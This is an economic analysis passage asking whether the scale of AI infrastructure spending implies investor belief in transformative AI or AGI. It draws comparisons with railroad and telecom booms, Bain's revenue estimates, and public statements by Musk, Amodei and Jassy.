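The AI figure is a projection, and the lower investment total in the October version of the model would reduce it to about 3.2%. Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings that he compiled the historical figures on different bases. The railroad figure leaves out locomotives and rolling stock, so the true gap between railroads and AI is probably smaller.

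The railroads are the best evidence that spending on this scale doesn't require a belief in explosive growth. Investors put more than 2% of GDP into them every year for two decades. According to Wachter and Wachter, American GDP per person rose 2.8-fold between 1850 and 1910, or only about 1.7% a year. Many people would call railroads transformative because they changed how Americans lived and worked, but they didn't multiply the growth rate.

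Investors in past booms didn't always invest wisely. Ahamed (2026), a historian of financial crises and author of the book *1873*, wrote in *The AI spending boom terrifies me* that his research on the railroad boom of the 1870s had left him "genuinely frightened" by the AI buildout. The telecoms boom left companies with networks they couldn't fill. In both cases, heavy spending reflected investors' hopes but was a poor guide to their returns.

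Wachter and Wachter take a more favorable view of the railroads. American track grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890 and peaked at 254,000 in 1916. Owners abandoned around 63% of that, but mostly decades later, after cars and highways had taken their customers.

This long life is also the main weakness of the comparison. If track lasts 40 years, a dollar invested in it has to bring in about 20 cents of revenue a year to earn a 10% return at a 50% margin, compared with 39 cents for AI. At those rates, a year of railroad building at 2.24% of GDP required extra annual revenue of about 0.5% of GDP, while a year of AI building at 3.63% requires 1.4%, about three times as much. AI investors have to expect faster and larger sales than railroad investors did, but that is still a much weaker expectation than world growth of 30%, or even 6%.

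### Bain's missing $4.2 trillion

Bain's estimate is the strongest evidence that the spending depends on transformative AI. Bain calculates that AI must bring in $6 trillion of revenue in 2031, but the uses it can identify supply at most $1.8 trillion. The remaining $4.2 trillion or more has to come from self-driving vehicles, robots and products that nobody has yet identified.

If that money came from doing people's work, and AI companies received half of the wages saved, AI would have to do 14% of the world's paid work beyond the uses Bain had already counted. If they received a fifth, AI would have to do 35%. A technology that could earn that much from vehicles, robots and unknown new products within five years would be close to general automation, meaning AI that can do most kinds of work.

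This argument is good about Bain's $6 trillion but weaker about the companies, because none has said it plans on Bain's ratio of revenue to capital spending, and they could earn a 10% return with much less than $4.2 trillion of extra revenue.

The companies also don't have to decide on their 2031 spending now. Amazon can buy chips in 2026 because it expects to rent them out until 2032, then wait to see whether new products appear before it buys the chips for 2031. Only the money a company has already spent or promised is evidence of what it believes.

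Future spending could be stronger evidence of what companies expect from AI. In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, the boom is over by 2031 and the five companies spend only about $440 billion a year replacing old capital. They spend about $1.2 trillion if there is one further boom and $3.2 trillion if there are two. Bain's projection of $1.5 trillion for 2031 and Goldman's baseline of $1.6 trillion cover more companies, but both are well above the moderate scenario. If companies spend that much, and keep it up after their older chips have had time to earn or lose money, the spending will be harder to explain unless they expect at least one more large jump in what AI can do.

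### AGI as a stated motive

Some of the people involved say openly that they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all intellectual work. Wachter and Wachter report that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in May 2026 that the economy would probably double in five or six years. That would take growth of 12–15% a year. SpaceX's stock market filing puts the market for its AI business at $26.5 trillion a year, including $22.7 trillion that is one estimate of the entire digital economy. Wachter and Wachter treat the $26.5 trillion as a ceiling rather than a forecast.

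Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" arriving by about 2028. Wachter and Wachter interpret this as the equivalent of 300 million extra workers producing $52 trillion a year. In their model, reaching that output would take about three more booms, one more than in the singularity scenario. Amodei also expects the industry to spend several trillion dollars a year on infrastructure by 2028 or 2029.

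Amazon, the largest spender, gives more ordinary reasons. When it announced in February 2026 that it would invest about $200 billion that year, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, cited strong demand for existing products as well as opportunities in AI, chips, robotics and satellites. He expected a "strong long-term return on invested capital". Meta calls its AI research group Superintelligence Labs, but when it raised its spending forecast in April, it attributed the increase mostly to higher component prices.

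These statements are weak evidence in both directions. Musk and Amodei were raising money from investors who might pay more for a share of a transformed economy. Jassy was writing to shareholders worried about cash, so he had reason to make the plan sound prudent. But the boldest predictions come from a small part of the industry, measured by spending. Wachter and Wachter estimate that SpaceX's AI business will invest about $40 billion in 2026, around 5% of what it and the five larger companies will invest in total.

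Cahn has long suspected that companies were spending partly because they expected AGI, which he considered a bad reason. In his 2024 essay for Sequoia Capital, he called it a delusion to think that AGI was coming tomorrow and that everyone had to stockpile GPUs. The title of his 2025 essay, *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, suggests he thought the spending now depended on a miraculous rescue. But the cloud companies he called an oligopoly would have reason to spend to defend their market even if they shared his doubts about AGI.

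Belief in AGI can also drive the spending even if the hyperscalers don't share it. Amazon's plans for 2027 rest partly on commitments from OpenAI to use about two gigawatts of its chips and from Anthropic to use up to five. Both companies may have ordered that much because they expect AGI, and investors may have funded them for the same reason. Amazon only has to believe that the two companies will keep paying for as long as the chips last.
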